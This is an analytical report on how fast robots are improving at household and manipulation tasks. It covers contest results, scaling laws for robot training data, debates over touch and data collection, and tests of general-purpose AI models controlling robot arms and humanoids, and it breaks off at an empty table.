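According to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, a Chinese company peeled oranges, unlocked doors and turned socks up to 35% faster than Physical Intelligence had, using 30% fewer training samples. This is the right kind of comparison because both companies did the same chores. But 35% is the largest speedup, so the others could be much smaller, and faster robots aren't necessarily more reliable.

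Holson published a harder list in January 2026:

- **Eggs:** catch one that someone throws; fry one sunny side up and plate it; separate the yolk using the shell.
- **Tools:** clean up a large ketchup spill without leaving residue; hammer in a nail; throw a yo-yo.
- **Bedroom:** make a bed; put on a fitted sheet; put on a duvet cover.
- **Fingertips:** open a granola bar; turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it; sort a poker hand.
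- **Whole body:** carry a coffee table through a door with a person; take out the rubbish; get into a car and buckle up.

Several of these tasks need quick reactions, which none on the first list did. Others take a long time. A robot allowed ten times as long as Holson took would have 46 minutes for the duvet cover.

In early September, more than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of the fifteen, and none seems to have appeared since. The closest results come from the second Games. Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) describes a hotel event in which each robot had half an hour to deliver luggage, restock towels and make a bed. Teams could use teleoperation for half the marks, so a neatly made bed wouldn't necessarily earn Holson's medal. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress*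 (2026) reports that robots at the Games struggled to hammer nails.

Robots completed twelve tasks from the first list in under four months and none from the second in about ten months, but this doesn't show a slowdown, because Holson deliberately made the second list harder. Nor does an unclaimed medal prove that robots can't do the task. The silver medal for the door task on the first list is still unclaimed, although Physical Intelligence has done the harder gold-medal version, so perhaps nobody has bothered to try for it. Still, anyone who saw the rapid progress on the first list as the start of a runaway process would have expected at least a few medals from the second by now.

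### A household contest with two editions

The best repeated test of chores is the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which takes place in a simulator. Teams submit software for a two-armed robot on wheels, which has to complete whole household jobs, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The organisers supply 200 teleoperated demonstrations of each job. They rank teams by a Q-score, the fraction of a job's goals that the robot achieves, so a robot that puts away three of four plates would get 0.75. They also record how often the robot finishes the entire job.

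Robot Learning Collective, an independent team, won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge with a Q-score of 0.260 on hidden test versions of the tasks, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. Its robot finished 12.4% of jobs. The team entered again in 2026, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the result. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the runner-up's report. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports scores for a third 2026 system, A²-MEAS, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics.

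| Year | System | Tasks | Q-score | Whole job finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Winner | 50, hidden versions | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2026 | Same team's learned model | The same 50, public versions | 0.371 | not given |
| 2026 | Second place | 100, hidden versions | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026 | A²-MEAS | 100, public versions | 0.641 | 45.4% |

Results from the two years are not directly comparable because the organisers changed the test. They doubled the number of tasks, raised the number of simulated homes from three to seven and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules also announce a limit on how long a robot may take to respond. These changes should make the second contest harder.

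However, the 50 new tasks may be slightly easier than the old ones. People took 397 seconds on average to demonstrate a task in the 2025 set and 352 seconds in the 2026 set. Larchenko and colleagues' learned model scored 0.371 on the old tasks and 0.392 on all 100, which implies about 0.41 on the new ones. The change of tasks therefore raised that team's score by about 0.02, which is too little to explain most of the rise from 0.26 to more than 0.6.

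The cleanest comparison is the second row, which has the same team, the same tasks and less time. Larchenko and colleagues attribute their gain to longer training, demonstrations from the extra tasks, improvements to the model and bug fixes. They had concluded in 2025 that their model was undertrained. Some of the improvement in the field as a whole is probably of this kind, as teams get to know a test and copy what worked. He and colleagues, for instance, borrowed the 2025 winner's way of tracking how far through a job the robot has got. A contest's second year may well bring larger gains than its fifth. (Larchenko and colleagues raised their final score by handing some tasks to a general-purpose language model, which the 0.371 leaves out. He and colleagues used no closed models at all.)

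Tests on real robots provide some support. The Shanghai team ran its new action model and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from 2025, on the same 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 attempts at each task. π0.5 succeeded in 27% of attempts and the new model in 58%. The team chose the tasks and built one of the two models, so this result deserves less weight than a contest with hidden tests, but the gain is similar in size.

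Success on household tasks that robots have trained for has roughly doubled in a year, and slightly more than doubled at the top of the BEHAVIOR rankings. That is fast, but it doesn't show how quickly robots are improving at tasks they haven't trained for. Holson told Scientific American that even a different table, lamp or sock might make Physical Intelligence's robots fail. The results also can't show whether progress is accelerating, because two contests give only one rate of change, and it takes at least three to see whether that rate is rising. The real-robot projects RoboArena and RoboChallenge are too new to provide the missing data.

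### Why steady gains can look sudden

Between the two BEHAVIOR contests, the best hidden-test results in the table rose 2.4-fold on the Q-score and 3.3-fold on whole jobs completed. Arithmetic may explain part of this difference, and it also matters for anyone judging from outside whether robots are about to become useful.

A small improvement in a robot's success rate on single steps can take it from failing almost every long job to finishing most of them. Suppose a job has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently. The chance of finishing the job is the per-step success rate raised to the 50th power. At 90% per step, the robot finishes about 0.5% of jobs. At 99% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%.

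Now suppose that engineers halve the failure rate per step every year, with no acceleration at all.

| Year | Failures per step | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 73% |

A customer who needs a robot to finish at least half its jobs would find none worth buying for the first two years, but would find one in the third. Optimists can therefore argue that robots could be improving rapidly even while they fail almost all long jobs. But a sudden rise in the number of jobs robots finish, which optimists often cite, doesn't show that a feedback loop has started, because steady improvement would produce the same rise.

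Real steps aren't independent, and treating them as if they were can make the estimated success rate for a whole job too low or too high. Failures often cluster, which makes the estimate too low. If a robot works flawlessly in nine kitchens and fails at every step in the tenth, its average success per step is 90%. It finishes 90% of jobs, but the estimate for a 50-step job would be 0.5%. The estimate can be too high when a step succeeds in a way that ruins a later one, for example when a robot picks up a cup at an angle from which it can't put the cup down. Steps also differ in difficulty. A job with 49 steps that succeed 99.9% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time will succeed less than half the time, however much the other 49 improve.

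The calculation's biggest omission is recovery from mistakes. It counts the first failure as the end of the job, but a person who drops a sock picks it up. If a robot could notice each failure and try again with the same 90% chance, its success rate per step would rise to 99% with one retry and 99.9% with two. Its chance of finishing the job would rise from 0.5% to 61% with one retry per step and 95% with two, even if it got no better at first attempts.

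Today's robots are bad at recovering from mistakes. The roboticist Jonathan Roberts considers recognising that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next the hardest part of a task. Larchenko and colleagues found that a single failed grasp ended many of their robot's attempts, and that the human demonstrations contained almost no recoveries for it to learn from. They added 70 recordings of people rescuing the robot from failures while it set up a coffee station. Its Q-score on that task rose from 0.267 to 0.367, a difference that could easily be chance.

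The Shanghai team got a much clearer result with real robots making pour-over coffee. At two steps that involved handling the filter, the robot's ordinary policy recovered from a failure in only 14 and 8 of 100 trials, presumably because it tended to repeat the mistake. When the team added a small network that adjusts the next attempt based on recent movements, recoveries rose to 94 and 82 of 100.

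If every step of the imaginary 50-step job worked like the first of those two, with a 90% chance of success at the first attempt and the measured chance of recovery after a failure, the robot would finish about 1% of jobs without the extra network and 74% with it. This extrapolates optimistically from one step of one task, and retrying can't fix some failures, such as a dropped egg. Still, better recovery alone could make a robot much more useful, even in a year when its success at the first attempt didn't improve.

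## Will more data give robots dexterity?

Most robot companies hope to fix weak grasps and poor recovery with more data. They are following the example of language models, which improved largely because engineers trained bigger networks on more text. Brooks thinks the plan will fail because the companies are recording the wrong things. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley who co-founded the warehouse-robot company Ambi Robotics, thinks it will work eventually but that the data will take far too long to collect. They published their arguments in August and September 2025, and two start-ups have since produced relevant results.

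### Brooks's argument from touch

Brooks argues that a humanoid needs roughly human dexterity because its builders want it to take over any manual job without changes to the workplace. Figure and Tesla hope to achieve that dexterity by training neural networks on video of people using their hands. Their approach follows the success of end-to-end learning with speech, images and text, where a network learns every step from input to output with few hand-written rules.

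Brooks replies that none of those inputs was really raw. Speech software typically cuts sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and measures how much of each pitch a frame contains. Telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of the signal a listener needs, to fit more calls onto one wire. Image networks had a structure modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, which let them recognise a shape wherever it appeared in the picture. Language models split text into word fragments from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and writing is an old technology for storing language. In all three cases people already knew how to capture a signal, store it and replay it to someone else, which Brooks says nobody has done for touch.

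The other premise is that dexterity depends on touch. Brooks points to two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she fumbles at the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and the muscles separately sense how hard they are pulling. Video records neither kind of sensation, and Brooks concludes that no amount of it will teach a robot to be dexterous.

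He also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of rule. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go, whereas a policy goes straight from sensor readings to movements. A robot may have to learn both the plan and the adjustments.

The evidence for touch is good, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, using her eyes and the forces she could still feel in her muscles. She took four times as long, which is within the usual range for today's robots, though she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, which no robot has had. The history also supports Brooks less than it seems to. Many image models have since dropped the structure borrowed from the visual cortex. They cut a picture into patches and learn most of the rest, so a front end that engineers needed when data was scarce may become unnecessary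 when it is plentiful. Physical Intelligence's robots also made their sandwich without touch sensors, apparently because the camera images showed enough about force. Cameras can't always show this, for instance when the fingers hide the object or when a tight screw looks the same as a loose one.

Better hardware might supply the missing signal. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* reports that companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a single robot fingertip, but that none of these sensors withstands heavy use. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* says the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity. That may be true of their joints, since some have 27 independent movements and a human hand has about two dozen. But according to Second Thoughts, no robot hand yet combines human levels of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

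Brooks accepts learning in principle. He praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a robot hand with touch sensors sits about ten centimetres from the operator's own hand and copies its movements. The operator feels some of the force at the joints, and the computer records what the robot's fingers touch. Agrawal told Quanta Magazine that robots that work like humans will have to master physics, meaning force and inertia. If Brooks and Agrawal are right, companies need a different kind of data, because more of the present kind will improve dexterity only to a point.

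### A gap of 100,000 years

Goldberg's objection is about the quantity of data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with motor commands, and the largest teleoperated dataset reported at the time held about one year of it. Many people and robots working in parallel took a little under a year to collect that year of data. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to match the amount of data used to train chatbots.

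A rough check on text alone gives a similar figure. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 131 million words a year and 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is roughly the amount of text used to train a large language model. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said that the calculation covered only text and that robots would probably need much more data because their task is more complex.

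Nobody knows whether that last step is right. An hour of reading and an hour of folding towels contain different kinds of information, and a robot doesn't need to know history to fold towels. The estimate gives a useful sense of scale, but it can't show how much data would be enough.

The assumption about speed was out of date within months. In November 2025, MIT LIDS's seminar notice *MIT Robotics Seminar* (2025) still described the gap as 100,000-fold. That month, the start-up Generalist announced GEN-0, a robot foundation model trained on 270,000 hours of data from people and machines handling objects. By April 2026, the company had more than 500,000 hours.

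| Collection | Years of continuous data | Goldberg's 100,000 years is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated dataset, mid-2025 | about 1 | 100,000 |
| Ambi's package-sorting robots, over four years | 22 | 4,500 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 31 | 3,200 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | at least 57 | 1,750 |
| All of YouTube | 35,000 | 3 |

The rows cover different kinds of data. Ambi's robots record real motor commands, but only for handling parcels. YouTube videos show almost everything people do with their hands, but Goldberg argues that software can't yet recover precise three-dimensional movements from flat video. Generalist's recordings come mostly from people wearing inexpensive sensors, so they wouldn't count under a strict reading of Goldberg's definition.

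Generalist's total nearly doubled in five months, which is close to what collecting at a steady rate would produce and need not mean exponential growth. The company was already collecting over 10,000 hours a week in November, and 22 weeks at 10,000 hours would have brought its total to about 490,000 hours. At that rate, reaching 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years, so companies will have to collect much faster, find cheaper substitutes or learn more from each hour.

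### What a scaling law says

A scaling law describes how much a model improves as its training data grows. A common form is

E(D) = E₀ + a·D^(−b)

E is the model's error, such as the average distance between the movement it predicts and the one a person made. D is the amount of data. E₀ is the error that would remain even with unlimited data of this kind. The rest, a·D^(−b), shrinks as D grows, and the exponent b sets how quickly.

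If b = 0.3, for example, each halving of the reducible error requires D to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. Cutting the error to a quarter therefore takes a hundred times the data, and cutting it to an eighth takes a thousand times. Closing Goldberg's whole 100,000-fold gap would leave about 3% of the reducible error. These increases are steep, but an engineer can at least predict them and plan for them.

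The formula also shows where Brooks and his opponents differ. If video can't show how firmly the fingers are holding a glass, the model has to guess, and the resulting error is part of E₀. A touch sensor might lower E₀, but more video shrinks only the other term. So performance could improve smoothly with data for years, as the companies expect, and still level off short of human dexterity, as Brooks expects.

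The most careful measurements come from Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers that carry a camera, then ran over 15,000 attempts on a real robot. Their two main tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. Testers gave each step of an attempt zero to three points without knowing which model was in control. (The bottle cap stayed on, so no water flowed.)

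Robots' scores in unfamiliar places rose along a power law as the number of training places and objects grew. Adding demonstrations with the same object in the same place helped much less. With 32 places, each with its own object, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. Lin and colleagues then tried this approach on two new tasks. Four people gathered the data in one afternoon, and the robot succeeded in 87.5% of attempts at folding towels and 90% of attempts at unplugging chargers, in rooms and with objects it had never encountered.

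This result is encouraging because it concerns transfer, and because the robot had a camera on its wrist and no sense of touch. It also changes the meaning of D, since ten times the data has to mean something like ten times as many different kitchens. High scores still take a lot of data. On the fitted curve for the mouse task, a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 combinations of place and object, 37 times as many as the team had. The team didn't test that prediction, nor did it test transfer to new tasks, which it thought would need data from thousands of tasks.

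### Does better prediction mean more finished tasks?

Prediction error is a fairly good guide to usefulness for language models, but a worse one for robots. Lin and colleagues compared their testers' scores with the model's prediction error, measured as the average squared difference between its movements and a person's. As they added places and objects together, the error fell and the scores rose almost in step. When they added only objects, the error went up at 16 objects even though the robot was pouring slightly better. They also compared a model trained in full with one in which they adjusted only a small part. The second model had a lower prediction error (0.0049 against 0.006) but also a lower score (0.72 against 0.90).

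There are at least two likely reasons. First, most moments in a demonstration are easy, such as moving the arm through empty air, and a few decide whether the attempt succeeds, so averaging the error over all moments hides the important ones. Second, the error is measured along the path a person took, so it doesn't show whether a robot that has drifted off that path can find its way back, which is the recovery problem again.

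So Generalist's results need to be read with some care. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) reports a power law relating prediction error to the amount of training data. The company trained copies of its model on different amounts of general data, gave each copy the same further training on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how well it predicted the next movement. More general data lowered the error on all 16. A model with one billion adjustable numbers stopped improving as the data increased, while versions with six and seven billion kept improving.

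Generalist also tested the models on real robots, with evaluators who didn't know which model they were watching. Models with more general training finished more tasks after only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from combining all the general data with more than 550 hours of task-specific data. In these experiments, models with lower prediction error finished more tasks. This tends to hold within one training recipe, but prediction error is a poor way to choose between recipes.

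Neither team measured the floor, E₀, which is the error that would remain however much data was added. Generalist's formula has no E₀, so it implies that enough data would remove every error. Lin and colleagues left the term out because they had only six points per curve, too few to estimate it. A curve that is still falling doesn't show where it will level off, so these studies support the claim that data helps, but they don't refute Brooks.

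In April 2026, Generalist announced a successor, GEN-1, and compared success rates on three tasks.

| Task | GEN-0 design, no general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 was also faster, folding a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0. In longer runs it folded 86 T-shirts in a row and packed blocks more than 1,800 times without anyone stepping in. If the company didn't pick these runs out of many, the T-shirt run is consistent with a true success rate of 97% or more, and the block run implies a rate well over 99%. The company chose the tasks, however, and acknowledges that others it tried fell short of 99%.

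The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence of what data does than the rise from 64% to 99%, because it compares the same design without and with general training. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the company nearly doubled the data, but it also used more computing power, let the robots learn from practice, added human guidance and changed how the model runs. The failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. If failures shrank in proportion to the reducible error and b were 0.3, 1.85 times the data would have cut them by about 17%, to roughly 30%. Even with the steepest exponent that Lin and colleagues found for real scores, 0.84, a 36-fold improvement would require about 70 times the data. Most of the gain probably came from better methods and more task-specific practice, so it is weak evidence that data alone will give robots dexterity.

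### When does the data flywheel turn?

Every method so far needs someone to fund data collection. In a data flywheel, customers fund it by paying for work the robots do while collecting data. Goldberg thinks this is the practical way to close the gap and gives two examples. Waymo's driverless taxis record their trips, and Waymo uses the recordings to improve the cars. Ambi's robots have sorted more than 100 million packages in four years, and the data helped the company build a second product, which stacks packages.

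Both companies got started before their machines were fully reliable. Remote operators advise Waymo's cars in unfamiliar situations, and people help when an Ambi robot drops a package, which happens a few times an hour. Both also combined machine learning with what Goldberg calls good old-fashioned engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to make the first machines good enough to sell. He accepts that systems trained purely on data will eventually outperform this combination, but he disagrees with the optimists about how they will get enough data in the meantime.

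General-purpose robots have no such starting point, which is the catch-22 that 1X's founder described. The thousands of industrial robots already at work provide little useful data. According to Goldberg, their owners save little of it, partly because a welding arm that repeats one path all day produces nothing new to record.

Progress can slow down even after companies start selling robots that collect data. Suppose again that halving a robot's failures takes ten times the data. If halving the failures also leads customers to deploy ten times as many robots, data arrives ten times as fast and the next halving takes as long as the last. If they deploy twenty times as many, the next halving takes half as long. If they only triple the fleet, it takes more than three times as long. Demand could jump more than tenfold when robots reach a level of reliability that many buyers require, such as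 99%, and then rise slowly until robots reach the next such level. In that case, progress would speed up only temporarily. The calculation assumes that each new robot adds as much variety to the data as earlier ones did, but a thousand robots in similar warehouses would add much less than a thousand in different homes.

Companies are therefore looking for ways to get the data before they have useful robots:

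- **Wearable sensors.** People wear a device or hold a gripper while they do ordinary jobs. They can feel what they are doing, unlike most teleoperators, so their movements already reflect touch even if the device records only pictures and motion. The robot still has to work out from the pictures what the person felt, and it has a different body.
- **Data factories.** Companies in China and the United States pay people to operate robots all day. In the interview that The Robot Report published, Goldberg points out that eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data. Figure's planned spending of $100 million, reported by TBPN Digest, would buy 3.3 million hours if an hour cost $30, which is an assumed price. That is about 380 years of data, far more than anyone has reported but still only 0.4% of Goldberg's total.
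- **Simulation.** Computers can generate practice in any quantity, as they do for running and dancing. Goldberg considers simulation unreliable for manipulation, since an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. The Allen Institute's robots, which worked without any real training data, suggest that this objection may weaken.
- **World models.** A model trained on ordinary video can picture what a task should look like halfway through, and the robot can then aim for that picture. This borrows knowledge from the internet without needing motor commands for it, though a plausible picture doesn't specify how hard to grip.

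The robot's own attempts are another source of data, and the best evidence that they help comes from Physical Intelligence's latest model, π0.7. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model partly on recordings of earlier models at work, including their failures. To keep the model from copying the failures, the team labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from one to five, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, the software prompts the model for a fast attempt of quality five with no mistakes. A version trained without these recordings did worse on every task in the comparison, especially in successes per hour.

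The labels also determined whether extra data was useful. Ai and colleagues trained eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the human demonstrations, each with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving as worse demonstrations were added, while those without labels could get worse. This matters for a flywheel, in which data from working robots is used to improve them, because those robots will produce a lot of mediocre data. So far, though, this process has run only in a laboratory, and people still have to label the data for quality and mistakes.

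On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets other companies upload data, adapt its models and run them on their own robots. If Physical Intelligence can also learn from what those robots do, it will be able to gather varied data without building or selling robots.

### New objects, new tasks and new robots

More data would help much less if a robot needed fresh recordings for each job. A general-purpose robot has to transfer what it has learned to new jobs, and π0.7 is the strongest recent test of whether current methods allow this. It is a vision-language-action model with about five billion parameters that controls robots with pincer grippers. It can make espresso, peel vegetables and replace a bin bag without extra training for each task. Ai and colleagues report that it often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and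 60% to 80% of the time on tasks or task-robot combinations that were not in that data.

A success rate of 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks would have been hard to imagine for the single-skill robots of a few years ago, but most of these tasks were short, such as wiping a pair of headphones or scooping rice into a cooker. Robots did less well on longer ones. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes engineers telling a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, it did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The engineers then used those spoken instructions to train a second model to instruct the robot. With that model's guidance, the robot could do the job without a person's help, and nobody had steered its arms at any point.

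After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two recordings in its own data of a robot closing an air fryer, and some related ones in a public dataset. These looked quite different from the task, so the robot probably did combine skills rather than replay one. But Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data it is hard to say which tasks are truly unseen. Transfer will become harder to tell from memory as companies collect more data, although the difference may not matter to customers if the robot can load the air fryer.

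Another experiment supports the idea that transfer depends on varied data. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the 20% of their robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did substantially worse on unfamiliar short tasks, even though both had the same amount of data. Lin and colleagues had found the same pattern for variety in places and objects. Estimates in hours, including Goldberg's, do not account for variety.

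Hurst objected that the internet holds no record of the motor commands a robot needs. π0.7 partly answers this. The company had recorded laundry folding only on small, light arms. It then had the model fold shirts with two much larger and heavier industrial arms, which had done other tasks in the training data but never laundry. The model succeeded 80% of the time. It also gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the big arms better than the tilted grip people had used on the small ones. Ten experienced operators, folding shirts with the big arms by remote control for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. People would do far better with their own hands, but the result still shows that a company doesn't need a separate record of every task for every robot. Hurst could reply that someone still had to record the folding, and that shirts are among the objects robots have practised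 with most.

LeCun objects that these systems react without predicting what their actions will do. *Yann LeCun Argues Robots Need World Models, Not More Datasets*, a second-hand summary from Geeky Gadgets, presents this as a choice between world models and more data. Results from π0.7 suggest that the two can be combined. It uses a small world model to generate images of the next stage of a task. In one test, the robot needed these images to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because its training data contained many examples of the reverse task but none of this one. Prediction therefore helped in the kind of unfamiliar case LeCun has in mind. But the world model itself learned from large amounts of images and video, and it generates one goal at a time, whereas LeCun wants a robot to imagine several actions and compare their results. No experiment reviewed here has tested his full proposal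 against a model like π0.7 with the same data.

Reports from outside the companies are less favourable. Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article says that the most advanced robots are highly likely to fail on anything outside their training data. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) says that no robot model yet has a human worker's ability to switch tasks and learn on the job. The first claim is too strong if the 60% to 80% success rate holds up in other laboratories. The second is fair, because an employer wouldn't keep a new worker who failed at one unfamiliar task in three and couldn't quickly learn from the failures.

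Companies get round weak transfer by retraining their robots. A new task usually requires this, but a new mug or towel may not, since the robots that Lin and colleagues trained could handle new objects of a familiar type. Generalist says that each of its 99% results took about one hour of robot data, and that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data. Here an early advance does make later ones easier, because general training done once reduces the data needed for every task added afterward. An hour of data per task is manageable for a factory with twenty tasks that stay the same for a year, but it is a much larger obstacle in a home, where the next task might be one that nobody has recorded, such as opening a jammed drawer.

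## Can general-purpose AI models speed up robotics?

Robot companies have to pay for almost all their training data. General-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and interpret images, have improved much faster than robots, and other companies have paid for that improvement. If these models can also do useful work in robotics, they could speed up the field even if a data flywheel never starts.

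A speedup from general-purpose models wouldn't be a feedback loop within robotics, because better robots wouldn't make those models better. Robots would benefit only as long as the models kept gaining skills that robots need.

### Why better chatbots haven't meant better robots

Until recently, new general-purpose AI models made little difference to robots. *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes general-purpose AI and robotics as weakly coupled. The small image-and-text model inside a vision-language-action model already recognises objects and interprets instructions well enough, so a more capable one wouldn't fix a robot's poor grip.

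Robot models also stay small because they need to react quickly. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the largest version of Google's first vision-language-action model, from 2023, had 55 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could give at most three commands a second. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, has only 3.3 billion and takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second of movement. The largest robot models in wide use today have about 15 billion, while OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have trillions. The smaller models therefore contain much less knowledge.

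FAI argues that progress in general-purpose models could abruptly start to speed up robotics much more than it does now. Above some threshold of ability, these models might control robots themselves or greatly improve the way engineers train robot models. Robotics would then stop following its current path, and scaling laws fitted to robot data would underestimate how fast robots could improve. The argument is hard to refute because nobody knows where the threshold is, but it implies that at some point a new general model should do far better on robot tasks than earlier ones did.

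A general-purpose model could help in three ways. It could control the robot directly, choosing each movement. It could plan the job and supervise a trained policy that makes the movements. Or it could do an engineer's work, writing controllers, building simulations and training policies, and play no part once the robot is running.

### Anthropic's tests

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a broad comparison of these approaches, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). It covered four control methods and twelve general models from five companies, tested on robot arms, four-legged robots and a humanoid, almost entirely in simulation.

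| Method | What the model does | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses every force or small movement | Completed 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks with an arm |
| Written controller | Writes a program that then runs the robot | The best programs balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
| Policy control | Instructs or corrects a trained policy | Did far better than direct control, but worse than the policy alone on familiar tasks |
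| Reinforcement learning | Designs the reward and the training, then uses the resulting policy | Usually did worse than a written controller on simple tasks |

The composite score more than tripled, from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's older models, to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The score averages very different measures, such as how long a robot stays balanced and how often an arm finishes a chore, so 0.389 doesn't mean that Mythos Preview completed 39% of the tasks.

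The kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, come from a standard test called LIBERO. Each model had 200 attempts, and the best direct-control result was 11 successes, or 5.5%. Understanding Robots reports 86% for MolmoAct, a specialised robot model. No general model ever got the humanoid up from the floor. In the direct-control trials with legged robots, the simulator paused to give the model time to respond. Balancing in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced only 0.2 to 0.4 without extended reasoning, so they would have to become at least 200 times faster.

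To test supervision, Berman and colleagues had MolmoAct propose each arm movement and let a general model accept, edit or replace it. Every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode MolmoAct too often when the proposals were good. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, the strongest general models sometimes succeeded, though with only 36 attempts per model. A supervisor is useful if it can tell when MolmoAct is about to fail, and these models weren't yet good at that.

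The models also had trouble working out where things were. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the arm tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it was given a marker it could move over the camera image to look up the object and distance at that point. A compass reading helped every model navigate. Other visual aids helped less. In an office, Claude Opus 4.6 steered a real four-legged robot using a camera view with a crosshair drawn on it. The model noticed a small bin to the left of the crosshair and concluded the way was clear. The robot walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

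### The jump in September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two months after Anthropic's tests. RoboCurve, an independent evaluator of robots, tested whether general-purpose models could put a block in a bowl by directly controlling a robot arm. Its co-founder Jay Chooi told Understanding Robots that the success rate rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. A sudden rise like this fits the leapfrogging argument, although the test covered only one easy task.

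Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* broke down the scores and found them very uneven. Astra did extremely well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with tasks that needed precision. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths. If RoboDojo had included a couple more precision tasks, another model might have come first.

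*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the speed because it tested general models on a physical two-armed robot. The five tasks included standing cups upright and stacking blocks. Astra scored 41% when it wrote a program in advance to run the robot, and 88% when it watched the scene and chose each command live, presumably because it could respond to what had gone wrong. But live attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for a program, and there were only five live attempts per task. Fable 5.1 scored about the same with both methods, because even when acting live it wrote short scripts for almost every command.

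A general-purpose model can be better than a specialised robot model at deciding what to do, but much slower at carrying it out. Understanding Robots reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 could put a block in a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, which meant removing the paper first. It took seven minutes, about 60 times as long as the seven seconds a specialised model took.

### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

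The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general models on a physical robot arm in October and on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in November. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the second test. Each model had five practice attempts at a task, during which it could write notes and code. It then made ten scored attempts using those notes and code, each in a new room with different lighting and details. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, which the models had failed to do in Anthropic's tests.

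GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 complete successes in 100 attempts and a score of 71.0, which includes partial credit. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, doing a sum on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. All nine models walked the robot past packages to its goal every time. But together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry into the washing machine.

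Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* lists scores for all nine models, which show how much newer releases differ from earlier ones on the same tasks.

| Model family | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
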